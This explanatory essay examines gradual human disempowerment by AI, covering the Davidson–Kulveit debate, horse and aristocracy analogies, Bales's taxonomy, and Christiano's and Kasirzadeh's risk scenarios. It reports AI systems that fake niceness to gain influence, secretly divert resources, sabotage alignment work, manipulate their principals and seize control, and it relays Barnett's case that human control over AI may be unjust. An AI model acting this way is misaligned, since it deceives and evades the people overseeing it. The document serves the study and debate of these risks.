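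Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if alignment is solved. He guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but gives no absolute figures. He called his essay rough notes from a couple of days' thinking. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that a risk does not have to match the largest ones to be worth considering, and Davidson softened his wording in response.

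### Whom the AI serves

Kulveit's main reply was that holding an office is different from having control. Kulveit's example was the British king, who does not control the tax authority that is formally his. When its earliest predecessors began collecting customs, in about the 13th century, kings had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money. Kulveit sees no reason to expect the formal powers of a president or chief executive to be more durable than the king's.

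Kulveit also thinks Davidson is wrong about who controls large institutions. In his view, a few dozen people do not really control a state or a big company. The person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant, and a chief executive who stopped pursuing profit might soon lose the job. Kulveit therefore expects institutions to align their AI to their own interests rather than to those of their leaders.

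He described two possibilities for the US government's AI systems. If they are aligned to the state in general, officials end up approving whatever the systems propose, and no human has real power. If they are aligned to the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

Davidson asked what would cause government AI to serve the state rather than the people in office, and why those people wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

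Of Kulveit's two possibilities, only AI that answers to nobody in particular would complete the second stage of the horse argument, in which the few lose power too. AI that answers to the president would leave one person holding most of the power, which is the first stage. Democracies have good reasons to avoid AI that answers to one person, since their laws exist partly to stop officials from treating the state as their own. But a dictator, or a founder with a majority of a company's votes, could choose it without changing much about how the institution works. So it is, oddly, more plausible that the few would lose power to AI that answers to nobody in a well-run democracy than in an autocracy.

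Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, extended the point about institutions to a world where everyone has an AI representative aligned to them personally. Companies and states would have representatives too, and could afford more powerful ones. Today, someone who sues a large company faces other people and may outsmart them. In future, the same person's cheap AI might face a far better one.

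Kulveit argues that companies would also gain more from the change than individuals. At present a company's thinking is spread across many human brains, so information gets lost and coordination is difficult. AI systems could share information and plans with almost no loss. Even if every AI were equally capable, a company's AIs would all work towards one goal, while citizens' AIs would each work towards a different person's goals.

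This argument is mostly about ordinary people and applies less well to the few. A chief executive's personal AI might also be weaker than the company's, but a chief executive, unlike a customer, can usually order changes to the company's systems. Kulveit acknowledges that the outcome is uncertain, because nobody has a good theory of how bargaining works between AI systems of unequal ability. His research group tried to study this with experiments but had to cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money.

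The few can also keep their money and offices and still come under others' influence. Davidson argued that as long as people are much richer than AI, their spending will determine what culture AI produces. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. As an example, he said that people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power can influence what Elon Musk thinks through anonymous social media accounts, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich.

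Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, unlike the people behind those accounts. Another commenter doubted that ownership would help much, because the owners might be shareholders in companies that compete to produce the most effective clickbait.

### Trades and bargains

Leaders might also knowingly give up long-term control. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader who accepts a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years before an AI takes over. Each such deal puts pressure on everyone else. Even a leader who cares about the distant future needs power now to influence it, and may be unable to keep up without making the same deal.

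Davidson thought this story must involve misaligned AI, because otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that would go on representing the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, saying the cause was simply people choosing selfish, short-term goals when they face trade-offs. But the co-author did not explain why the leader would face a trade-off here. If aligned AI is just as competitive as the alternative, the leader can pursue short-term goals without giving up long-term influence. The trade-off exists only if aligned AI is slower, more expensive or less effective.

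The co-author's other point was that cooperation creates gains, and there may be no obviously right way to divide them. For example, suppose that after 20 years the two blocs want to agree to grow at the same speed. The delegating bloc would want to keep the current shares of 72 and 28 percent. The cautious bloc would want to return to equal shares, since it fell behind by being careful. Both would gain from ending the race, but the cautious bloc's position gets worse while they argue.

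Good advice may not be enough to prevent this. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people can see a world war coming and still fail to stop it, and that trying to prevent one can even make it more likely. He also gave the example of companies growing more bureaucratic, which everyone recognises but hardly anyone manages to stop. He still regards aligned AI advisers as the biggest reason for hope. They would help people coordinate, but AI would also strengthen the pressures that make coordination necessary, and he doesn't know which effect would be stronger.

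A commenter on Davidson's essay asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Davidson conceded that, in his view, AI advisers are more likely to give enough warning of a disaster that would kill everyone than of relative disempowerment, in which people survive but the future is much worse than it could have been.

### Davidson's case for the other side

Davidson also wrote the strongest argument he could against his own view. He imagined starting with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs that each develop their own AI, and hundreds of firms that adapt it for particular markets, rather than with a small elite.

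This is a problem for the two-stage argument. The more the first stage concentrates power, the easier it should be for those who still hold it to prevent the second. Two leaders have only one relationship to manage, while 20 companies have 190 pairs of rivals. Humans as a whole may be more likely to lose control if power stays fairly widely spread, in which case the second stage would happen instead of the first rather than after it.

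In Davidson's scenario, hundreds of executives, officials and owners would have to agree, and democratic checks and balances would make it harder for governments to commit. None of these people expects to die, so they have weaker selfish reasons to act than they would in a war. Some refuse any deal with opponents whose beliefs they find intolerable, even when both sides would benefit.

They also cannot check each other's promises. To confirm that another country's AI will keep an agreement, one country's AI has to inspect its code and training data for anything hidden. The other country won't allow this, because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets. It would have to inspect that AI before trusting it, and the first country would refuse for the same reason.

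Ideas also change, as people adopt *successionism*, the belief that AI should take over from humanity, or say they don't care what happens in 20 years. These views justify what they already have commercial reasons to do. Davidson doubts that culture would change this much, partly because radical change often comes when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and lose touch, and that almost everyone could soon be in that position.

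Davidson then asked whether any of this could happen even if alignment were solved. Companies might know how to build truthful AI but choose not to sell it, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems would make the companies look bad. Governments might want AI that praises their motives. Executives might come to believe their own publicity, and then even the people at the top would have no honest adviser to warn them.

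A minority could still insist on honest AI and keep its share of the world's wealth, which Davidson puts at less than 1 percent. But if people voted on how to use the resources of space, that minority would lose.

He found this version more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. AI has to be truthful about anything its users can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also have strong reasons to want honest advice, and the companies could keep a truthful model for internal use. This last point matters most for the few, who would have access to that model.

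### Kings and aristocrats

The British monarchy is a good example of an office that outlasted its power, but it did not give up all of that power peacefully. The commenter who cited the fates of Charles I and James II added the American Revolution and the execution of Louis XVI of France. British kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully only after these events, when they knew what could happen if they refused. The commenter thinks the equivalent for AI would be a violent seizure of some countries followed by the surrender of others, which is closer to a sudden takeover than to a gradual loss of control. Duvenaud similarly thinks the most likely course is a slow weakening until much of the military is automated, followed by something faster, such as a coup.

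The same commenter described a peaceful way for kings to lose power. Most good writers were not aristocrats, and many argued for giving more power to the people. Kings and nobles read their work and were sometimes persuaded. AI that produced the most engaging books and videos could likewise persuade people to hand over power.

The French court read Voltaire partly because few writers who supported the aristocracy were as witty. AI would make wit abundant, so even if people who wanted humans to stay in charge paid for only 1 percent of the AI systems producing content, their material might be about as engaging as everyone else's.

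Another commenter argued that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. Nobles accepted a king because the royal court settled their disputes, and they could remove one who became too unpopular. When kings later gathered real power, they undermined the reason for having a king. If this is right, kings were like horses in that their position depended on being useful to the people who kept them.

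Aristocrats are a better match for the two blocs. Their share of the economy shrank without anyone having to overthrow them. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a post by Kulveit and colleagues, wrote that economic growth often makes groups lose relative power, and gave the aristocracy's decline in the Industrial Revolution as his main example. Millidge uses the same example.

In all these cases, however, power went to people who wanted it for themselves. Parliament had its own aims and did not take orders from the king, and industrialists competed with landowners rather than working for them. A closer parallel to the second stage with aligned AI would be a king whose loyal servants took his power while still doing everything he asked. The history supports Kulveit's claim that title and wealth are weak protection, but it doesn't show that power would pass to obedient AI.

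### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

By late 2026, there was some evidence of how AI companies and governments behave when they have reasons to slow down. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

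These pauses show that a leading company will accept some delay when it is worried about its own systems. But they were short, and OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement, so they are weak evidence about whether rivals could keep to a burdensome limit for years.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a proposal closer to what Davidson has in mind. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

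Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Both sides can find support here. Two fierce competitors were publicly discussing a common limit within a week, which is easier to explain if the competitors are few and can see the danger. But they had not agreed on how to measure what they wanted to limit, and a deal that companies can get around has the same weakness as one in which cheating goes unnoticed for years. Any measure would probably also restrict some companies more than others, which again raises the problem of how to divide the gains.

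States have agreed on less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

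Davidson's argument depends most on the agreement of the two countries missing from the list, and Google owns a large share of the world's AI compute. The two countries may still join a later agreement, perhaps once the danger is more obvious. The leaders in 2026 also lacked the superhuman advisers that Davidson assumes, so we cannot tell from their record what better-advised leaders would do.

It also mostly concerns AI that might escape control or cause serious accidents. Leaders whose AI did exactly what they asked would have less reason to stop, and might see no need for an agreement.

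### If the AI is misaligned

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses a modest standard, under which an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks such AI could still lead to gradual disempowerment, without power ending up concentrated. He agrees that only misaligned AI could cause gradual disempowerment if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection. Davidson accepts Kulveit's standard for the sake of argument, and says he would then worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

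Davidson finds the second stage much more plausible if AI is misaligned. Leaders could no longer trust their advisers, and they would be using their formal powers and wealth through systems that did not fully serve them.

Suppose the delegating bloc's AI secretly diverts half of what its leaders' holdings earn each year and reinvests it for its own purposes. The bloc still grows by 10 percent a year, but the part its leaders control grows by only 5 percent. After 20 years, they control no more than the leaders of the cautious bloc do, and AI controls about 60 percent of the delegating bloc. People still control 57 percent of the two blocs' combined holdings at that point, but only 18 percent after 50 years.

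By their own standards, the only thing the delegating leaders have gained is a bloc with a much larger industry and army than their rival's. They would have strong reason to stop once they noticed the diversion. The process would continue only if they failed to notice or believed that a smaller bloc would leave them defenceless. In the most extreme version Davidson considers, people have to use AI that takes more than 99 percent of the value for itself, because anyone who refuses cannot compete.

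Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Developers could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If those systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work and pretend to be loyal, and the danger would then be AI that deliberately seeks power. He accepts that slight misalignment might last if AI aimed only to score well on its tasks, and neither helped with alignment nor hid its failures.

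The co-author who described the hundred-year deal expects misalignment to persist for economic reasons. Researchers might find a way to align AI that also makes it more expensive or less capable, and companies under pressure might not use it. Whether the few could use loyal AI without falling too far behind then depends on whether it sets them back once or keeps slowing them down. The same difference mattered for the cautious bloc, which kept 48 percent after a short delay but only 28 percent after 20 years of slower growth.

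Even an aligned AI could help its owner down this path. It might truthfully tell a leader that it could build a more powerful successor with a 90 percent chance of being loyal too. A leader about to lose to a rival might accept. If each successor carried the same risk, the chance that AI was still loyal would fall below half with the seventh.

Misalignment would also be more dangerous after the first stage than before it. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. The few would remove that protection from everyone, including themselves, by replacing their workers, soldiers and officials with AI. If the AI later stopped obeying them, they would have nobody left who could run things without it.

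## Whether losing power means living badly

People who had lost all their power might still live well, if whoever held it wanted them to. Horses never had any power, and many horses alive today probably have easier lives than those that pulled buses and ploughs. Americans now keep most of their horses for sport or company.

But this group includes only the horses that somebody wanted. Farmers never bred replacements for most of the working horses of 1920. The average horse's life can therefore improve while the number of horses collapses. It is hard to say whether the horses that were never born lost anything, since they did not suffer.

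People who are alive when AI takes over their work are more like the working horses of 1920 than today's riding ponies, which were born after machines had replaced working horses. Some American farmers kept their old horses out of affection, while British owners sent hundreds of thousands to slaughter, and the horses had no say in either case.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, still farm with horses. One commenter on the horse analogy joked that from a horse's point of view, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. The Amish also keep their own way of life, though they have very little influence over the society around them. But they own land, sell what they produce and have legal rights, so they don't depend entirely on their neighbours' goodwill.

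### Power over people and power to live well

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales separates two meanings of power. *Power over* people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. *Power to* is the ability to do a broad range of things, such as finding food and shelter, forming friendships and building a good life.

One party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients gain too. Bales uses this to show a gap in the common argument that AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that humans will therefore lose theirs. The power that helps with almost any goal is power to do things, and AI could gain a lot of it without taking it from people.

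Even an AI with power over people might leave them able to live well. It could pay them to work, and protect itself by denying them a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Bales therefore distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment.

| Kind | What happens | Could people still live well? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI has illegitimate power over people | Perhaps, if it uses that power gently |
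| Incapacitation | People can no longer build good everyday lives | No |
| Disenfranchisement | People lose their influence over the course of civilisation | Yes |

In one of Bales's examples of disenfranchisement, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI takes the rest of the Milky Way. This could happen if AI cared a little about people, or if people had weapons so destructive that attacking the Earth would not be worth the risk.

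Disenfranchisement of this kind is an extreme form of relative disempowerment, and severe incapacitation is absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of Indigenous cultures in North America, which experienced both. Colonists took most of their land, and governments forced many Indigenous people onto reservations. Many of their descendants have medicines and goods that nobody had in 1492, but little say in what happens on the continent. Comparing living standards then and now would miss the suffering in between, which Indigenous people had become too weak to prevent. So relative disempowerment can be dangerous even while people are living well.

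In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objected to its definition of "disempowerment". He said it did not distinguish a world in which people receive less than 1 percent of income but live very well from much worse outcomes. Such a world is at least arithmetically possible, since 1 percent of an economy a thousand times as large as today's would be ten times everything the world now produces.

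The outcome for people depends partly on AI's goals. Bales contrasts a system that advises on one share trade in the next minute with a system that aims to make as much money as possible, without limit, for ever. Only the second goal gives a system a reason to take everything. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI is far more capable than people and has goals of the second kind, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

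### Land for horse feed

Lowenstein expects the worst outcome. He points out that people are fond of horses and still keep quite a few as pets, but were not fond enough of them to keep using huge amounts of land to grow their feed. Keeping a horse means giving up whatever else its owner could have done with the land. An AI with goals of its own would face the same tradeoff for every field and power station it left to people.

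Affection can stay the same while this cost rises. Suppose a family would give up to $500 a year to keep an old horse. They would keep it if they could rent out its pasture for $300 a year, but not if they could get $2,000.

Lowenstein also uses the history of the horse to argue that neither trade nor competition between AI systems is likely to protect people. Trade based on comparative advantage gave horses something useful to do, but their work still stopped covering their keep. Competition among their owners didn't help them either, because a farmer who kept unprofitable horses had higher costs than a neighbour who didn't. An AI that spared resources for people could likewise fall behind one that used those resources to grow.

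Bales is more hopeful about both. An AI that used force would risk retaliation from people, who would have AI systems of their own. If several powerful systems were competing, people might ally with some against others. Trade could then be less risky than force as a way for an AI to get what it wanted.

But people would need something to offer or threaten. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI is strong enough to overpower people but still has something to gain from their work or lose from their resistance. An AI beyond that zone would have little reason to rule people or trade with them, but it might still have a use for their land. Lowenstein's argument applies best to this kind of AI, and he recommends dramatically slowing or halting the development of advanced systems.

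### The cost of sparing everyone

Rob Wiblin argued the other side when he interviewed David Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours. He said that even half of the Earth's surface would be a negligible part of the resources in the solar system, let alone the universe, and asked why AI would care so much about getting the last bit.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on prices. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, a little less than it does now, and each of 8 billion people needs $10,000 a year. In the last column of the table, $1,000 of each person's $10,000 pays for land and energy, whose prices rise as fast as the economy grows.

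| Size of the economy | Share needed if prices stay the same | Share needed if land and energy prices rise |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 80% | 80% |
| 100 times larger | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.08% | 8.1% |

If prices stay the same, even slight concern for people would eventually be enough to keep everyone alive. If land and energy stay scarce, the cost of keeping everyone alive never falls below 8 percent of output, however rich the world becomes. An AI willing to spend 1 percent on people would then keep only some of them alive, much as Americans did with horses. Resources from space could keep land and energy prices down, but only if AI could get them cheaply enough before it wanted the resources people were using.

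Duvenaud expects something close to the last column. He thinks people might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grew around them, until some basic resource such as land or energy became scarce. Others might then think it "criminally decadent" for a few people to occupy an acre when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings, perhaps more sympathetic or morally superior ones. He compares this to property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. But he admits he has no conclusive argument against people living on a small share of the economy forever.

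Wiblin assumed that people would have secured an agreement giving them part of the Earth permanently. Duvenaud asked who the other party to that agreement would be. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. If the city has a single government that values monkeys, it can protect the forest. Otherwise the city spreads piece by piece, and eventually somebody lives next to the last bit of forest and wants to expand into it. The forest may be a negligible part of the whole economy, but it is worth a lot to that neighbour.

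One of Kulveit's co-authors added human representatives who sincerely act for the monkeys, though some monkeys have better ones than others. The representatives can see what is happening, but they can't always take part in creating wealth as freely as other humans, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies bid enormous sums for the forest, and governments tax it heavily. Despite their loyal representatives, even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their home, and then rent ruins them.

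Wiblin replied that the major powers would have to divide up space anyway to avoid fighting over it, and could settle the human share of the Earth at the same time. They might build an AI that everyone could inspect and trust to enforce the deal. Duvenaud agreed that coordination should get easier, but said human influence would be shrinking at the same time. If the means to enforce a deal arrived too late, the machines might make a deal without people.

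With a guaranteed income, people could also lose some control over reproduction, a protection that horses never had. Wiblin noted that some people would want very large families, and that everyone else would have to support the children. He expected that such a system would need to limit how many children people have. Duvenaud feared that without limits, people might have to have as many children as possible to keep their share of the wealth.

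### Barnett's defence of peaceful disempowerment

Barnett thinks losing power peacefully could be good. He told Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025 that few people regret the aristocracy's decline. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing, and some became industrialists themselves. Most other people gained. He expects people could likewise prosper alongside AI systems with different goals, through lawful trade.

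Duvenaud's impression is that the English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. Even if that is right, they fared far better than Britain's farm horses.

Another commenter asked Barnett what people could trade once machines did everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, which already supports many retired people. A third commenter worried that AI would earn higher returns than people and eventually own everything. Higher returns alone would not make people poor. If people and AI started with equal wealth, and people's grew by 3 percent a year while AI's grew by 10 percent, people would be more than four times as rich after 50 years, though they would own less than 4 percent of all the wealth. They would be in trouble if the price of land rose as fast as AI's wealth, as it does for the monkeys.

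Barnett also argued that law can protect the weak, since everyone is already powerless against the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it. The third commenter asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up laws that kept humans out of their habitats. Humans never needed a legal system that included those animals. Barnett's comparison is stronger if AI systems need property law to protect them from one another, and can't easily exclude people from its protection without weakening their own rights.

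Barnett's moral argument does not depend on people doing well. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argues that AI systems will probably be conscious and share many human concepts, so favouring human values over theirs is largely arbitrary. He would give them some control of the future, just as he would give it to human children who didn't share all his values. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a related point from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. If AI systems have interests of their own, keeping humans in charge could be an injustice.

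Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that someone might welcome an AI takeover because humans would otherwise mistreat AI forever. Duvenaud doubted that AI systems shaped by competition would treat one another any better, and thought they might create slaves of their own. Bales adds that if AI systems had moral status, it might be just for them to have most of the influence in a society they already shared with people. But that would not show that people ought to create such a society.

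### Kind owners

Even people who live well under AI may have lost their freedom. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, under which people are unfree whenever someone could interfere in their choices at will, whether or not anyone does. On this account, citizens are free under a government only if they can challenge it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow argues that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI, so people would be unfree under it even if it always asked what they wanted.

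Pettit's own example is a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse still wears a bridle, and the rider can pull on it at any moment.

Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning would count against God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in people's choices, and nobody could overthrow God. So anyone who would be glad for such a God to exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. But God in this argument is good by definition, whereas the developers of an AI could be wrong about its kindness. Some people don't mind the prospect of being pets. Luck quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who liked the idea of living as a household pet, "taken care of all the time".

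Sparrow's objection applies to human rulers too. If a few people controlled all the AI and nobody could remove them, everyone else would be unfree in Pettit's sense, however generous those few were. Most people would therefore lose their freedom in the first stage.

### Handing over decisions

Davidson thinks it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that handing it over might even increase people's effective control, because aligned AI would be better at getting them what they want. So once there is strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned, he opposes trying to stop it from replacing humans.

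It matters which decisions people hand over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, warns that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. The study gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant could work out how many jobs the project would bring and which animals would lose their habitat. If it also decided how much the forest should matter, the person would be approving a decision based on the AI's values.

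People also often delegate without losing power permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, Davidson's handover isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people can realistically reverse it. But competition with rivals could make reversing it impractical, even where people had the legal right to do so.

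Duvenaud is closer to Davidson on this than their other disagreements suggest. He told 80,000 Hours that a good future probably involves handing most decisions to AI, provided people would approve of the results if the AI asked them. But he opposes leaving the choice to competition. He thinks competition would preserve useful abilities such as sight and memory, but not things like children's laughter or the family farm, which people value for their own sake.

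Some people object that humans should not lock in their values, since the world would be worse if people a thousand years ago had done so. Duvenaud called this a moral optical illusion. He argued that the past looks worse the further back we go because we judge it by our own values, and that a future with different values would look wrong to us for the same reason. Wiblin answered that this assumes there are no moral facts to discover. If there are, he said, locking in today's values could be as bad as locking in the science of the year 1000. Duvenaud replied that competition would favour AI that cared about growth, whatever the moral facts were.

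## Gradual and sudden loss of control

Duvenaud imagines machines displacing people over decades, but much of the writing on AI risk describes an AI that seizes control within days. These scenarios differ in more than speed. The table compares both of them with a seizure of power by a small group of people, using five questions.

| Question | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover | Seizure by a human group |
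|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does it happen? | Over years or decades | In days or months, perhaps after long preparation | In days or months, perhaps after long preparation |
| Do AI systems seek power? | They need not | Yes | No, they serve people who do |
| Do AI systems act together? | Not by any plan | Yes, unless one is strong enough alone | Yes, on their operators' orders |
| Could people reverse it? | Easily at first, then at a growing cost | Hardly at all once it succeeds | Perhaps, since rulers die and fall out with each other |
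| Who holds power at the end? | No human | AI | The group |

If a group of people seized control, some humans would still be in charge, but most people would have as little say as under a takeover by AI.

Some risk researchers now treat gradual and sudden loss of control as separate dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists both among six catastrophic risks and describes each along seven dimensions. One dimension is whether the harm comes from one AI agent or from several interacting, and another is whether it follows a simple chain of causes or involves feedback loops. The seven dimensions do not include speed or reversibility, even though the two risks are named for their speed.

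Real events may combine features from different columns. Power-seeking AI could wait for decades before acting, and a chain of failures could bring down a society in a week even if no AI sought power.

### How the distinction developed

Kulveit and colleagues trace the worry about gradual loss of control to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, which lists the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary development among existential risks. Bostrom pointed out that such a "whimper" might take a long time, but that choices made in the near future could still determine whether it happened.

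Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe in his post *What failure looks like* (2019). Both assume that researchers have failed to make AI systems try to do what people want. He thought failure would probably look different from the stereotype at the time, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

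Christiano called the slow version "going out with a whimper". Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. An AI can learn to persuade someone to vote for a candidate by testing what works, but it can't learn this way to help that person work out whether the candidate deserves the vote. As AI improves, institutions get much better at the measurable goals. The police might make people feel safer by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in hugely profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

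People could correct these problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for people to reason about, and they would have to automate those too. Many people would be getting richer, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that people had lost control.

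Christiano called the fast version "going out with a bang". Training tries out many behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence will score well too, because doing its job well is a good way to get more influence. Giving more responsibility to the systems that seem nicest only makes seeming nice a better strategy. Christiano saw one reason for hope, which was that training changes systems a little at a time, so they might learn roughly the right goals before they were clever enough to fake them. He didn't know how often influence-seeking systems would appear.

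At first these systems would mostly be useful. A few might fail dramatically, for example an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But if people successfully dealt with every small failure, they might never get a medium-sized warning. Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have no more reason to cooperate. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

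Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's post as an argument against sudden disempowerment, but that description fits the first half of the post better than the second. Christiano doubted that AI would catch an unprepared world by surprise, but he thought a slow loss of control could end very suddenly.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. He imagined a world that has handed its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world", a group in which he loosely included AI, would oppose undoing it.

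In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) defines a *decisive* risk as the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems trivial but the total may do irreversible damage.

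The argument uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads from one part to the next, grows as the parts react to each other, and may eventually push the whole system past a threshold. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond by increasing it further.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and few new ones have replaced them because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Fake content is so convincing that rational public debate has become nearly impossible. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it fragile. Kasirzadeh does not try to work out where the thresholds lie.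 Jedlička objects that people in such accounts hardly resist.

Kulveit and colleagues place their argument in this tradition, but their scenario would look very different to the people living in it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, life gets visibly worse and then society collapses, so it is unclear whether anyone holds power at the end. In theirs, crime and petty corruption might fall while the economy boomed and public services improved. Institutions would keep working, but they would no longer need people or respond to them. A government watching for signs of crisis could therefore notice Kasirzadeh's scenario but miss this one. Unlike Christiano's scenario, it could happen even if each AI system were aligned to its user.

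Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who wrote in 2024 that he saw an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a personal judgement, and it is far more pessimistic than Davidson's view of gradual disempowerment by aligned AI, though Critch did not limit his estimate to aligned AI.

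The philosopher Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to criticise a model of how humanity might survive AI. Vredenburgh argues that the model needs to be more complicated because it leaves out some of the ways a threat could develop.

### Steady progress with abrupt effects

Jones argued in a five-minute talk in 2025 that a slow cause can have a sudden effect, using horses, chess and his own job at Anthropic as examples. The point is sound, but two of his figures are wrong and make the changes look faster than they were.

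According to Jones, engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, and then 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. But the number of farm horses and mules fell by only 60 percent in those years. His chart shows horses per person, which fell faster because the human population was growing. Even that number fell by only about 67 percent from 1930 to 1950, and by 89 percent by 1959.

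Jones also says that 93 percent of the 25 million horses of 1920 were gone "not very long after". That matches the fall in horses per person between 1920 and 1959. So his percentages are about right, but the change took three or four decades. He ends by hoping that people will get "the two decades that horses did", but horses had about twice that long, and breeders had begun to cut back before 1920.

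His chess figures have a similar problem. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Jones says that computers improved by 50 points a year, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90 percent ten years later. An expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of 382 points, and a score of 10 percent means trailing by as much, so the computer had to gain about 763 points. That would take about 15 years at 50 points a year, and doing it in ten would require about 76 points a year.

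The table shows what steady progress of 50 points a year would do to a grandmaster whose own rating never changed.

| Year | Grandmaster's lead | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,132 points | 99.9% |
| 2000 | 382 points | 90% |
| 2005 | 132 points | 68% |
| 2010 | −118 points | 34% |
| 2015 | −368 points | 11% |

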